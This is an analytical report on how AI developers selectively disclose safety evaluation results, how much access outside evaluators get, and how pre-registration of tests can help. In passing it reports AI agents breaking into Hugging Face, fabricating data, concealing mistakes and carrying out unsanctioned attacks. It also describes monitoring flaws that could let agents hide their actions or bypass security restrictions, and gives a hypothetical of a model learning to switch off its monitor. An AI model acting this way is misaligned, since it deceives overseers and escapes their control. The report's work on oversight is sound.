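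In September 2026 OpenAI said that, without a system for reporting its models' misbehaviour, its disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than they should have been. It announced such a system and described six cases from the previous six months, including fabricated data and concealed mistakes. It also promised to favour disclosure even when the importance of a case was unclear.

### Why published attacks usually work

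Academic papers on breaking safeguards have the opposite bias. Suppose 40 research groups each try a different attack on the same model. Four of the attacks get harmful answers to most requests and 36 achieve almost nothing. If only the four successful groups write papers, the literature will contain four attacks that work and no record of the 36 that failed.

How much harm it does to leave out failed attacks depends on the question. If a developer wants to know whether anyone can break its model, one successful attack is enough, because an attacker can copy the best paper, and the 36 failures are irrelevant. But someone who wants to know how well the safeguards resist a typical attacker, or whether this year's model is harder to break than last year's, needs the failures too. Without them, a model that withstood 36 of 40 attacks would look the same as one that withstood 10 of 14, since each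 would have four published successes against it.

Within a paper, researchers can also choose which models to attack, how many attempts to allow and which judge decides what counts as harmful. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) did not treat a higher attack success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear, which is a sensible rule for readers too.

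Papers that propose new defences are also more likely to be published when the defence works, so they probably make safeguards look stronger than they are. The two biases may not cancel out, because a reader who looks up attacks on a particular product will find mainly attack papers. The size of both biases is unknown, since experiments that were never written up are hard to count. Outsiders who test a model under an agreement with its developer may face contractual limits on what they publish, which the next section covers.

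### When silence reveals bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where sellers know more about their products than buyers do. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that, under certain conditions, buyers can infer from a seller's silence that the product is poor.

Suppose a test gives every model a safety rating from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and all five ratings are equally common. Developers can publish their rating or stay silent, but they can't lie. If they all stayed silent, readers would assume a rating of 3, the average, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing. Readers would then know that the unpublished ratings were between 1 and 3 and would assume a 2, so developers with a 3 would publish as well. The remaining ratings would average 1.5, so developers with a 2 would publish too. Only developers with a 1 would stay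 silent, and readers would infer that any unpublished rating was a 1.

This argument requires readers to know that the developer has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when they don't, developers with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for developers with no results. Suppose that only half of the models have been tested, chosen without regard to how safe they are, and that readers can't tell which. The untested models have an average rating of 3. If developers with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, the average for all the silent models is about 2.6. A developer with a 3 still gains by publishing, but a developer with a 2 now does better by staying silent.

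Real developers are less calculating than this, but a reader can also calculate the size of the effect from assumed publication rates. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 30% are unsafe and the test is always right. Developers publish 90% of good results and 20% of bad ones.

If every model is tested, 240 of the 300 unsafe models and 70 of the 700 safe ones will have no published result. The probability that a model with no published result is unsafe is then 240 ÷ 310, or 77%. If only half are tested, 150 unsafe and 350 safe models will have no result to publish, and another 120 unsafe and 35 safe models will be tested without a published result. Together, these groups contain 270 unsafe and 385 safe models, so the probability falls to 270 ÷ 655, or 41%.

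In general, if a share *t* of models is tested,

P(unsafe, given silence) = 0.3(1 − 0.2*t*) ÷ [0.3(1 − 0.2*t*) + 0.7(1 − 0.9*t*)]

| Share of models tested | Chance that a silent model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 25% | 34% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 75% | 53% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 100% | 77% |

Readers can infer much more from the absence of a published result as the share of models tested approaches 100%. Whatever that share is, only 9% of the models with published results are unsafe. A reader who relied on published results alone would underestimate the share of unsafe models in the field by a factor of more than three.

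The table assumes that developers choose which models to test regardless of how safe they are. If they avoid testing models whose safety they doubt, silence is stronger evidence that a model is unsafe. For example, if they tested a quarter of the unsafe models and three-quarters of the safe ones, a model with no published result would be unsafe 56% of the time. If they tested the same total number at random, the figure would be 45%.

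In the example, a reader who learns that a silent developer ran the test should raise the estimate from 41% to 77%. This suggests that a developer with a bad result has a reason not to reveal whether it tested at all. Google and an adviser to xAI nevertheless insisted in 2025 that tests had taken place. They may have judged that people would think even worse of a company that had run none. Google had also promised a report, so its silence was not yet final and readers had less reason to infer a bad result.

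The theory also limits what anyone can conclude about a single Chinese model from the SemiAnalysis audit. Suppose again that 30% of models are unsafe. Since 96.4% of the releases had no model-specific result, the chance that a model without one is unsafe can't exceed 0.30 ÷ 0.964, or 31%, even if every published result was favourable. When nearly every company is silent, readers can learn almost nothing about a model from its developer's silence. They could learn much more if a large American developer that normally publishes a card on launch day didn't do so.

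### How people interpret silence

People tend to be too trusting when information is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate.

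Players usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. The guessers understood that silence was a bad sign, but not how bad, so their guesses were too high on average and players benefited from hiding low numbers. The guessers did better when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because developers usually don't release results they have withheld.

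In a later experiment, *Complex Disclosure*, the same researchers required players to report the truth but let them make the report as complicated as they liked. Players chose complicated reports more than half the time, and their partners made systematic mistakes in reading them. A requirement to publish can therefore fail to inform readers if the important number is on page 180 of a system card.

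People seem to behave similarly outside the laboratory. Film studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because they expect bad reviews. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) found that such films earned more at the US box office than comparable films that critics had seen in advance, which suggests that some cinema-goers did not infer that the withheld films were probably bad.

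None of these studies concerned AI, and a regulator or specialist journalist may be more suspicious than a student in a laboratory or someone choosing a film. The press noticed within days that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had no cards. But a missing card is much easier to notice than one test left out of a 200-page card, and readers are more likely to forgive the missing test without realizing it.

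### Good reasons to withhold a result

A developer that finds a way to make its model explain how to build a biological weapon should not publish the method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information about biological tests into three tiers and suggests how to report it without helping attackers.

| Who should see it | Information |
|---|---|
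| The public | The research question, general methods, results on public benchmarks, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted experts, other developers and government agencies | Detailed descriptions of possible attacks, full methods, detailed analysis, and an outline of how testers enhanced the model |
| Only those responsible for the model's safeguards or who need the information to make a decision | Specific weaknesses, training data and private question sets |

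The Forum worries about "attention hazards" as well as dangerous instructions. Even a report without technical detail could draw a malicious person's attention to an idea worth pursuing.

Depending on the result, the Forum allows several items to move to a more restricted tier, including the main findings, the method of analysis and the names of the models tested. This is selective release in the sense this report uses, although the motive is to prevent harm. A developer could follow the guidelines in good faith and publish full details when its model proves harmless, but very few when it proves dangerous.

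The Forum reduces this bias by recommending that developers publish the overall level of risk even when a model crosses a danger threshold. Readers would still learn the conclusion, though not the details. But the Forum advises against revealing which model was tested when an exploitable weakness could significantly increase biological risk. Readers then couldn't tell a dangerous result from a test that nobody ran, which is the problem Dye described. The Forum suggests that developers could share information about a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This could protect the public from an unrepaired flaw without hiding it permanently.

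The document also reports that some experts want a higher standard of transparency when a developer claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. They argue that publishing how the developer tested the model gives attackers little to use if the claim is true, and that outsiders need those details to discover the mistake if it is false. The Forum's members could not agree on whether to publish how testers had enhanced a model, but the Forum suggests that a developer might safely state how many hours the testers spent on it.

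These proposals reflect the thinking of the Forum's member companies, and they give a developer considerable freedom to decide what is too dangerous to publish. A government agency or another trusted reader could check those decisions by reading the restricted material. The developer would still control the details, but someone else could also judge whether it withheld them because they were dangerous or because they were embarrassing.

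The case for delay is clearer in computer security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while attacking V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. OpenAI said it was disclosing the flaws to the software's maintainers. This let readers learn what the model could do while giving the maintainers a chance to fix the flaws before attackers could read the details.

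Some secrecy keeps tests useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A developer that keeps its questions private for the same reason can still publish the score. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists an unpublished biological test from the firm Gryphon Scientific among those OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

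Investigating an incident properly can also take time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in September 2026 that the company had been slower than it wanted to publish what its agents had done on the internet. According to TheWrap, he said it had to work through petabytes of logs and deal with the organisations affected. A premature report might have blamed the wrong model or missed the worst part. But the longer an investigation takes, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether the company is being careful or is reluctant to publish, unless it says early that something happened and when it expects to report.

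These reasons do not justify most of the omissions the audits found. Knowing a model's temperature setting would not help anyone build a weapon, and publishing the date of a test or the number of attempts would not reveal the test questions.

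## Who controls testing and reporting

Developers usually control what an outside evaluator can see and what it may report. The evaluator can judge whether a developer had a good reason to withhold a result only if it can see the material, and the public learns that judgment only if the evaluator may report what it saw.

### The powers involved

A competent and honest evaluator can still produce a misleading report if someone else makes the important decisions. A developer can give up some of these decisions and keep the rest.

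| Power | How it can shape an honest evaluator's result |
|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | The developer hires a firm whose methods tend to give low scores |
| Choosing the model version | The evaluator tests a checkpoint that behaves better than the one employees use |
| Choosing the questions | The evaluator looks for scheming and finds none, while the real weakness is in the monitoring software |
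| Choosing which staff the evaluator may interview | The people who saw a failed test are not on the list |
| Setting the duration | The work stops before the evaluator finds the best attack |
| Redacting the report | The conclusion stays in, but the evidence for it comes out |
| Setting the publication date | The report appears after customers have adopted the model |

Suppose five firms would honestly report that the model in the break-in example can solve 14, 17, 19, 21 and 24 of the 40 tasks, because they use different prompts and scaffolds. The developer treats a model as dangerous if it solves 20 or more. If the developer knows from past work which firm tends to get low scores, it can hire that firm and publish a score of 14 without the evaluator doing anything wrong.

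A list of approved interviewees can hide a problem even if nobody intended it to. Suppose 100 employees worked on a training run, and three of them saw an alarming result that never reached a written report. If the company picked ten interviewees at random, there would be a 73% chance that none of the three was among them. An evaluator who could question all 100 would be much more likely to hear about the result.

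A 2025 case shows how much the duration of testing can matter. The US government's CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, which worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, it would have reported in good faith, but wrongly, that the flaws could not be exploited.

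Developers have also influenced whether outside testers' findings reach the public. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reports these findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

An evaluator can at least refuse to give a formal assessment, as Apollo Research did for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers learn from a refusal that the testing was inadequate, but they learn little about the model, and Apollo's refusal didn't stop the release.

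### Two investigations inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated. Mother Jones reports that they initially had only two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

The three investigators had far more material than they could read themselves. Working eight hours a day for six days, at ten minutes per record, they could have read 864 records of what the agents did. They acknowledged in their report that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details.

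If an AI agent reports that a model attacked a server, a person can check the record it cites, but nobody can confirm that nothing similar happened in thousands of other records without reading them. The investigation is therefore better evidence that the incidents it found took place than that there were no others. With more days on site, the investigators still could not have read everything, but they could have checked larger samples of the agents' work.

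In a separate exercise between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

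The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another could have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. The evaluators had enough access to produce serious findings, but the public saw few of the details. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, so readers can't tell how much is missing.

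The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards by then, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Some delay was reasonable while OpenAI repaired the flaws, but by October the monitoring system had changed from the one described in the summary. The evaluators had assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI had been expanding it during the exercise.

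### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access to its internal systems, and Altman promised them "employee-like access". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the pledge included desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish.

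OpenAI's next announcement, on 22 September, was vaguer. The company said outside groups would be able to assess models during training as well as before launch, but it named no partner and set no terms of access. It also said it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work.

By then Anthropic had named its evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. That fulfills only the first part of the commitment; the rest depends on whether Accenture's staff can see the same information and ask the same questions as an employee could, and whether they can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. Anthropic has accepted an unflattering outside result before, when METR reported how one of its researchers had defeated the company's monitoring from the inside. But Accenture, unlike METR, depends on Anthropic for revenue.

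### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. The four have different tasks and terms. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length.

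| Evaluator | Task | Access | Extent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Six people for four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | One training run in the first phase | Findings, subject to redaction |
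| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, past records | Six weeks from early December | One report, subject to redaction, on released models only |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing models' internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Some findings as the work goes on; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

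Apollo's terms on redaction are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

The ban on redacting unfavourable findings still lets OpenAI ask for the evidence behind them to be removed if that evidence is confidential. Suppose Apollo finds that a reward for finishing tasks quickly taught a model to switch off a monitor. The design of the reward is a trade secret, so OpenAI could properly ask Apollo to remove it, along with the records that show its effect. Apollo could still publish its conclusion, but OpenAI could publicly dispute it, and readers would have no way to check it. If the same records had instead supported a favourable finding, OpenAI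 would have a reason to waive confidentiality and let Apollo publish them. Evidence for favourable findings would then reach the public more often than evidence for unfavourable ones, even if every redaction complied with the ban.

Apollo's right to describe the effect of redactions probably matters more, because readers can infer much more from a missing result when they know it exists (see the previous section). Under these terms, they would at least learn that OpenAI had removed evidence and which conclusion it supported. METR and Redwood did not have that right in the summer exercise, so the November terms are an improvement in this respect.

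Under a stricter rule for conversations with employees, Apollo can't publish information based on them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team reran a failed test until the model passed, and no written record survives, OpenAI can keep this out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI has a good reason to want a rule like this, because employees can be mistaken. It also has a legal reason to be cautious, because anything it attests to could become evidence in court. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued the company at about the time of the announcement, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

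UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it could be unfavourable.

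Transluce's task is what OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* calls a methodology review, in which outsiders assess how the company evaluates risk. Transluce can request more access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions, and how those decisions affected its conclusions, which will show readers what it wanted to examine but couldn't.

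The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one. The ban covers good and bad results alike, so it is not selective release in the strict sense, but it could still give the public a biased picture if internal models behave worse than released ones, as they did in the Hugging Face intrusion. For example, if OpenAI's tests caught 90% of deceptive behaviour in a released model and 40% in an internal one, Transluce could publish only the 90% figure. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings and could act on them, but it does not have to publish them.

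METR got a narrower task than it wanted. OpenAI admits in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal, which calls for a broad survey of misalignment. Mowshowitz notes that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI selected the training run to be studied, but METR sets its own priorities within that run and decides which experiments to try. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

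Goodfire's work looks least like an independent evaluation. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is less useful to an outsider who wants to know whether they are safe, because Goodfire will be helping to build the models that someone else would need to evaluate.

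### Whether the agreements keep the promise

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Critics say much the same about the whole programme. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation.

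Von Arx argues that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. The Hugging Face case supports her, because one OpenAI team knew about the agents' message board weeks before incident response leaders understood its significance. Colleagues can discuss something like this for weeks before anyone reports it, and an evaluator who sees only formal records will miss it.

Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's primary job. For example, an assessment of a training run would not reveal how staff respond to a monitoring alert.

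Some of the critics saw earlier negotiations from inside OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI later dismissed, was its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all after Altman's public commitment, and said nobody had a good answer.

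All three have a grievance against OpenAI, so their motives are open to question, but they also know more than most people about how it treats evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information in connection with an outside safety collaboration. He adds that the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage other employees from speaking freely to evaluators. If so, evaluators would learn less from interviewing staff than they might expect, even with an unrestricted right to do so.

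OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can use a set process to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside evaluators, said these evaluators would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. According to CNA, AI companies also worry that evaluators could pass trade secrets to rivals. That worry is reasonable, since the same few organisations work with several competing developers.

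"Employee-like" access may not mean access to everything, since an ordinary employee of a large company does not have that either. An employee would also probably be dismissed for publishing an internal finding, so the right to publish gives evaluators something that employees lack. But Altman had promised both that right and employee-like access, and the November terms restrict both. The terms fall short of his pledge, though they give evaluators much more than a few days with a near-final checkpoint.

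Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much of what evaluators examine. METR's summer exercise would not have met this high standard, but it exposed real vulnerabilities. Restricted access is most harmful when an evaluator finds nothing, because readers can't tell whether there were no problems or the restrictions hid them.

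The pilot may also have become narrower since the announcement. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo's research head Alex Meinke, OpenAI took the pilot to cover "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. The claim rests on one report from a small news site and needs confirmation. If it is accurate, Apollo's reports should show it, because the agreement allows Apollo to list the questions it could not assess.

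### The US government's confidential framework

Governments can demand things that a nonprofit can't, but they may also have more reasons to keep results secret. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government have their strongest models as early as 30 days ahead of launch, though it does not oblige them to. By the beginning of August, the White House had finalised a framework for testing them. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the framework or indicated when it might.

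Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results, or even say who had taken part. A company that did badly could therefore say nothing and look like one that had never applied. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", but did not say what the review found.

Like other testers, the government has good reasons to keep its methods secret, but these don't justify hiding the list of models it reviewed. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework, arguing that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

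The arrangement could also distort comparisons between countries. CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, including weaknesses in the model's safeguards, while the framework lets the government keep its reviews of American models private. Someone who relied only on the US government's published findings could conclude that Chinese models have more safety problems, when part of the difference came from what the government chose to publish.

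The White House Accord of September 2026 may produce more public information. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, and that its November agreements support this commitment. But the accord is voluntary, and OpenAI chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms.

### The UK institute's loss of access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) usually tests leading models before their release. In September 2026 it lost early access to at least one of them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* covers two episodes, and the evidence is much stronger for one than for the other.

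Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand, although it had given access to similar US bodies. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the model at its release. He also confirmed in the letter that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the institute had not lost access to American models in general.

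The evidence for the second episode comes from unnamed sources. Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI until US authorities had tested them. It said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior US official defended the request, saying that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had responded to ITPro by the time it published its article, and AISI's statement neither confirmed nor denied the report.

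The motive is also unclear. UK government officials told the Financial Times that the decision on Mythos 5.1 pointed to a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. If Politico's sources are right about the later models, the pressure came at least partly from the US government. Both explanations may be true, but neither is supported by a named source.

Losing a second government tester matters because testers can disagree, as AISI and OpenAI did about Astra's unsanctioned attacks. If only OpenAI and a confidential US review had examined Astra, the public might never have learned of the disagreement. AISI can still test a model after its release, but customers are using it by then, so acting on an alarming result can only limit the damage.

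### Payment and future access

Anthropic is to pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, according to Constantin. Accenture is also the largest customer for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. An evaluator in this position may report honestly, but it would risk a great deal of business by telling the public that Anthropic's models were unsafe. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its announcement, writing that the money should come from pooled or government sources and that it was paying Accenture itself because neither exists yet.

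Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a place to work. But Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, and have not settled the details. The six weeks that start in early December end in mid-January, so Transluce may be writing a critical report while negotiating for better access. METR has disclosed a similar incentive, as an earlier section described.

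According to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests independence, but a potential buyer could still come back, and a firm's owners would keep that in mind when deciding how to word a finding.

Evaluators' dependence on developers for contracts can bias the published record even if no evaluator softens its findings. Suppose ten evaluators work with developers, and each year the developers do not renew the contracts of the two harshest. After three years, most of the remaining evaluators will be relatively mild, and the average report will be more favourable than at the start, although every report was sincere.

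### Ways to protect evaluators' independence

The most direct remedy would be for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the evaluator. Developers could contribute to a common fund, whose managers would assign an evaluator to each company. A developer could still object to a particular person over security or a conflict of interest, the kinds of issue for which OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff, but it could not choose a lenient firm. The managers would need protection too, since the companies they oversee would be funding them. Government funding would avoid that problem but might bring the secrecy of the US framework.

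Longer agreements would help with evaluators' dependence on developers for future access. If an evaluator had a right to three years of access regardless of its findings, it would have less to lose from a harsh first report. The developer would need a way to end the agreement after a security breach, and a neutral party would have to decide whether a breach had occurred.

Someone neutral also needs to settle disputes over redactions. Transluce can take them to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the board of OpenAI's foundation. An outside expert with permission to read the full report could instead decide whether a passage was truly confidential. Developers would probably resist this, because a wrong decision could permanently expose a trade secret.

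An easier step is for evaluators to publish their testing conditions in a standard form. Transluce will do so using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator did this, readers could quickly see that one had four months and another had six days, or that only one could disclose redactions. This would not give evaluators more access, but developers might find it harder to insist on terms that looked worse than their competitors'.

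Even generous access would not guarantee useful evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that outside evaluators' access leads to useful results. An evaluator could spend four months in OpenAI's offices and learn a great deal without producing anything that would change a reader's mind.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. One claim in Apollo's pilot with OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove it. Supporting it is harder, because the evaluator has to show that it would probably have noticed an attempt. If Apollo could examine records of 30% of internal use, and its methods detected half of the attempts in those records, it would have a 15% chance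 of finding any one attempt. It would have an 80% chance of finding at least one of ten independent attempts, but would probably miss a single serious one. A report that found nothing should therefore state the share of internal use examined and the detection rate, or explain why OpenAI would not let Apollo estimate them.

Under this approach, a developer can avoid scrutiny of an issue by not making a claim about it. OpenAI's four claims to Apollo concern subversion by models, and none covers whether staff respond properly to warnings. Evaluators therefore need some freedom to add their own claims. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A developer could address this by stating in advance which findings would delay a release or stop a training run.

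## Fixing the rules before the results are known

Even independent evaluators can rerun a test until they like the result, or choose a scoring rule after seeing the answers. Pre-registration makes this much harder to hide, because they file a dated plan before they have any results. Gringras, who pre-registered his own study of scaffolds, calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

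### Writing and lodging the plan

The developer that may release its model only if the model answers at most 7% of harmful requests might include these entries in its plan.

| What the plan fixes | Example entry | What the team can no longer do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The release candidate, identified by its checkpoint number | Swap in a checkpoint that did better |
| Conditions | Temperature 1.0, the product's usual instructions, filters off | Report whichever setting gave the lowest rate |
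| Number of runs | 1,000 new requests, each sent once, with no early stopping | Stop at a lucky moment or repeat a failed test |
| Scorer | A named version of a judge model, its exact prompt, and a human check of 100 verdicts | Change judges after seeing the scores |
| Unusable answers | Retry once, then count the answer as harmful | Drop awkward answers |
| Pass threshold | At most 70 harmful answers | Redefine a pass |
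| Publication | The full result on launch day, or within 60 days if there is no launch | Withhold a bad result |

Researchers can easily forget to set a rule for unusable answers. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which offers a template for preregistration plans, warns that researchers can exclude refused or malformed answers, retry them or put them in a separate category, and can easily pick whichever option suits them afterwards. The template also asks researchers to describe how they developed the test. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one may be legitimate, but readers need to know how the team chose it. If the team picked the prompt that produced the fewest harmful answers, that prompt will probably keep producing few of them in the registered test.

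The team then files the plan with a registry such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date and keeps the original. Reuel and colleagues recommend doing this after building the test but before running it.

Software can enforce part of a plan. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers registered their predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and scoring scripts. After every request, their program compared the reported model version with the registered one and stopped if they differed. If the researchers later found a flaw in a criterion, their rules required them to issue a new version of the plan, flag the change in any results published under it, and leave the original in place.

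Teams often need to depart from their plans, and a good report lists every departure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how a team forecast GPT-5.4 Thinking's behavior in real use. The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026. On 20 April, after the model's release, it filed new forecasts from a more realistic simulation but kept its categories, measurement period, scoring rule and statistical tests. It reports that no member looked at the real outcomes until the next day. The team later corrected an error, which improved a rival method's results, and published the original, amended and corrected results together.

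Readers still have to trust that the team didn't look at the real-world data before the amendment, because the data had been accumulating for weeks and a registry cannot show who looked at it. The paper also places the first filing before the model's release, which doesn't quite fit the 5 March launch date in OpenAI's system card. This discrepancy hardly matters here, because the important date is when the team saw the outcomes, but readers can notice it only because both documents include dates.

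A plan can also allow some changes in advance. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a series of studies of a specialised language model, the plan for one experiment permitted a single change of graphics card and driver before a set point and required the team to stop after any later change. The team used its one permitted change. The restriction was sensible because hardware can alter scores, as an earlier section explained.

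### What a plan prevents and what it leaves

The plan in the table is to run one large test, which an unsafe model would almost never pass by luck. The developer could register another test after a failure, but readers would see both tests.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposal for checking claims that AI agents have made discoveries, limits repeated tests with an error budget. The evaluator decides in advance the total risk of a wrong pass it will accept, and every test that starts uses up part of that budget, even if nobody finishes it.

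An honest developer gains more from one large test than from the right to repeat a small one. Suppose a regulator accepts a 5% total risk of passing a model whose true rate of answering harmful requests is 10%. If the developer can take five tests of 100 requests and needs to pass only one, each test can carry a risk of only 1%, so the limit has to be three harmful answers per test. A safer model with a true rate of 5% would then have about a 77% chance of passing. With all 500 requests in one test and a limit of 38, the safer model would pass more than 99% of the time, and the risk of passing the worse model would be about the same (4%).

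The same proposal requires a claimed improvement to hold up even at the pessimistic end of its confidence interval:

LCB[*μ*(new) − *μ*(baseline)] ≥ *δ*

Here *μ* is the average score, LCB is the lower confidence bound on the difference, and *δ* is the smallest improvement worth having. A safety test could likewise require that the upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful answers not exceed the limit. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 7%, a developer could have at most 56 harmful answers in 1,000 instead of 70. A small or noisy test would then make it harder for the developer to pass.

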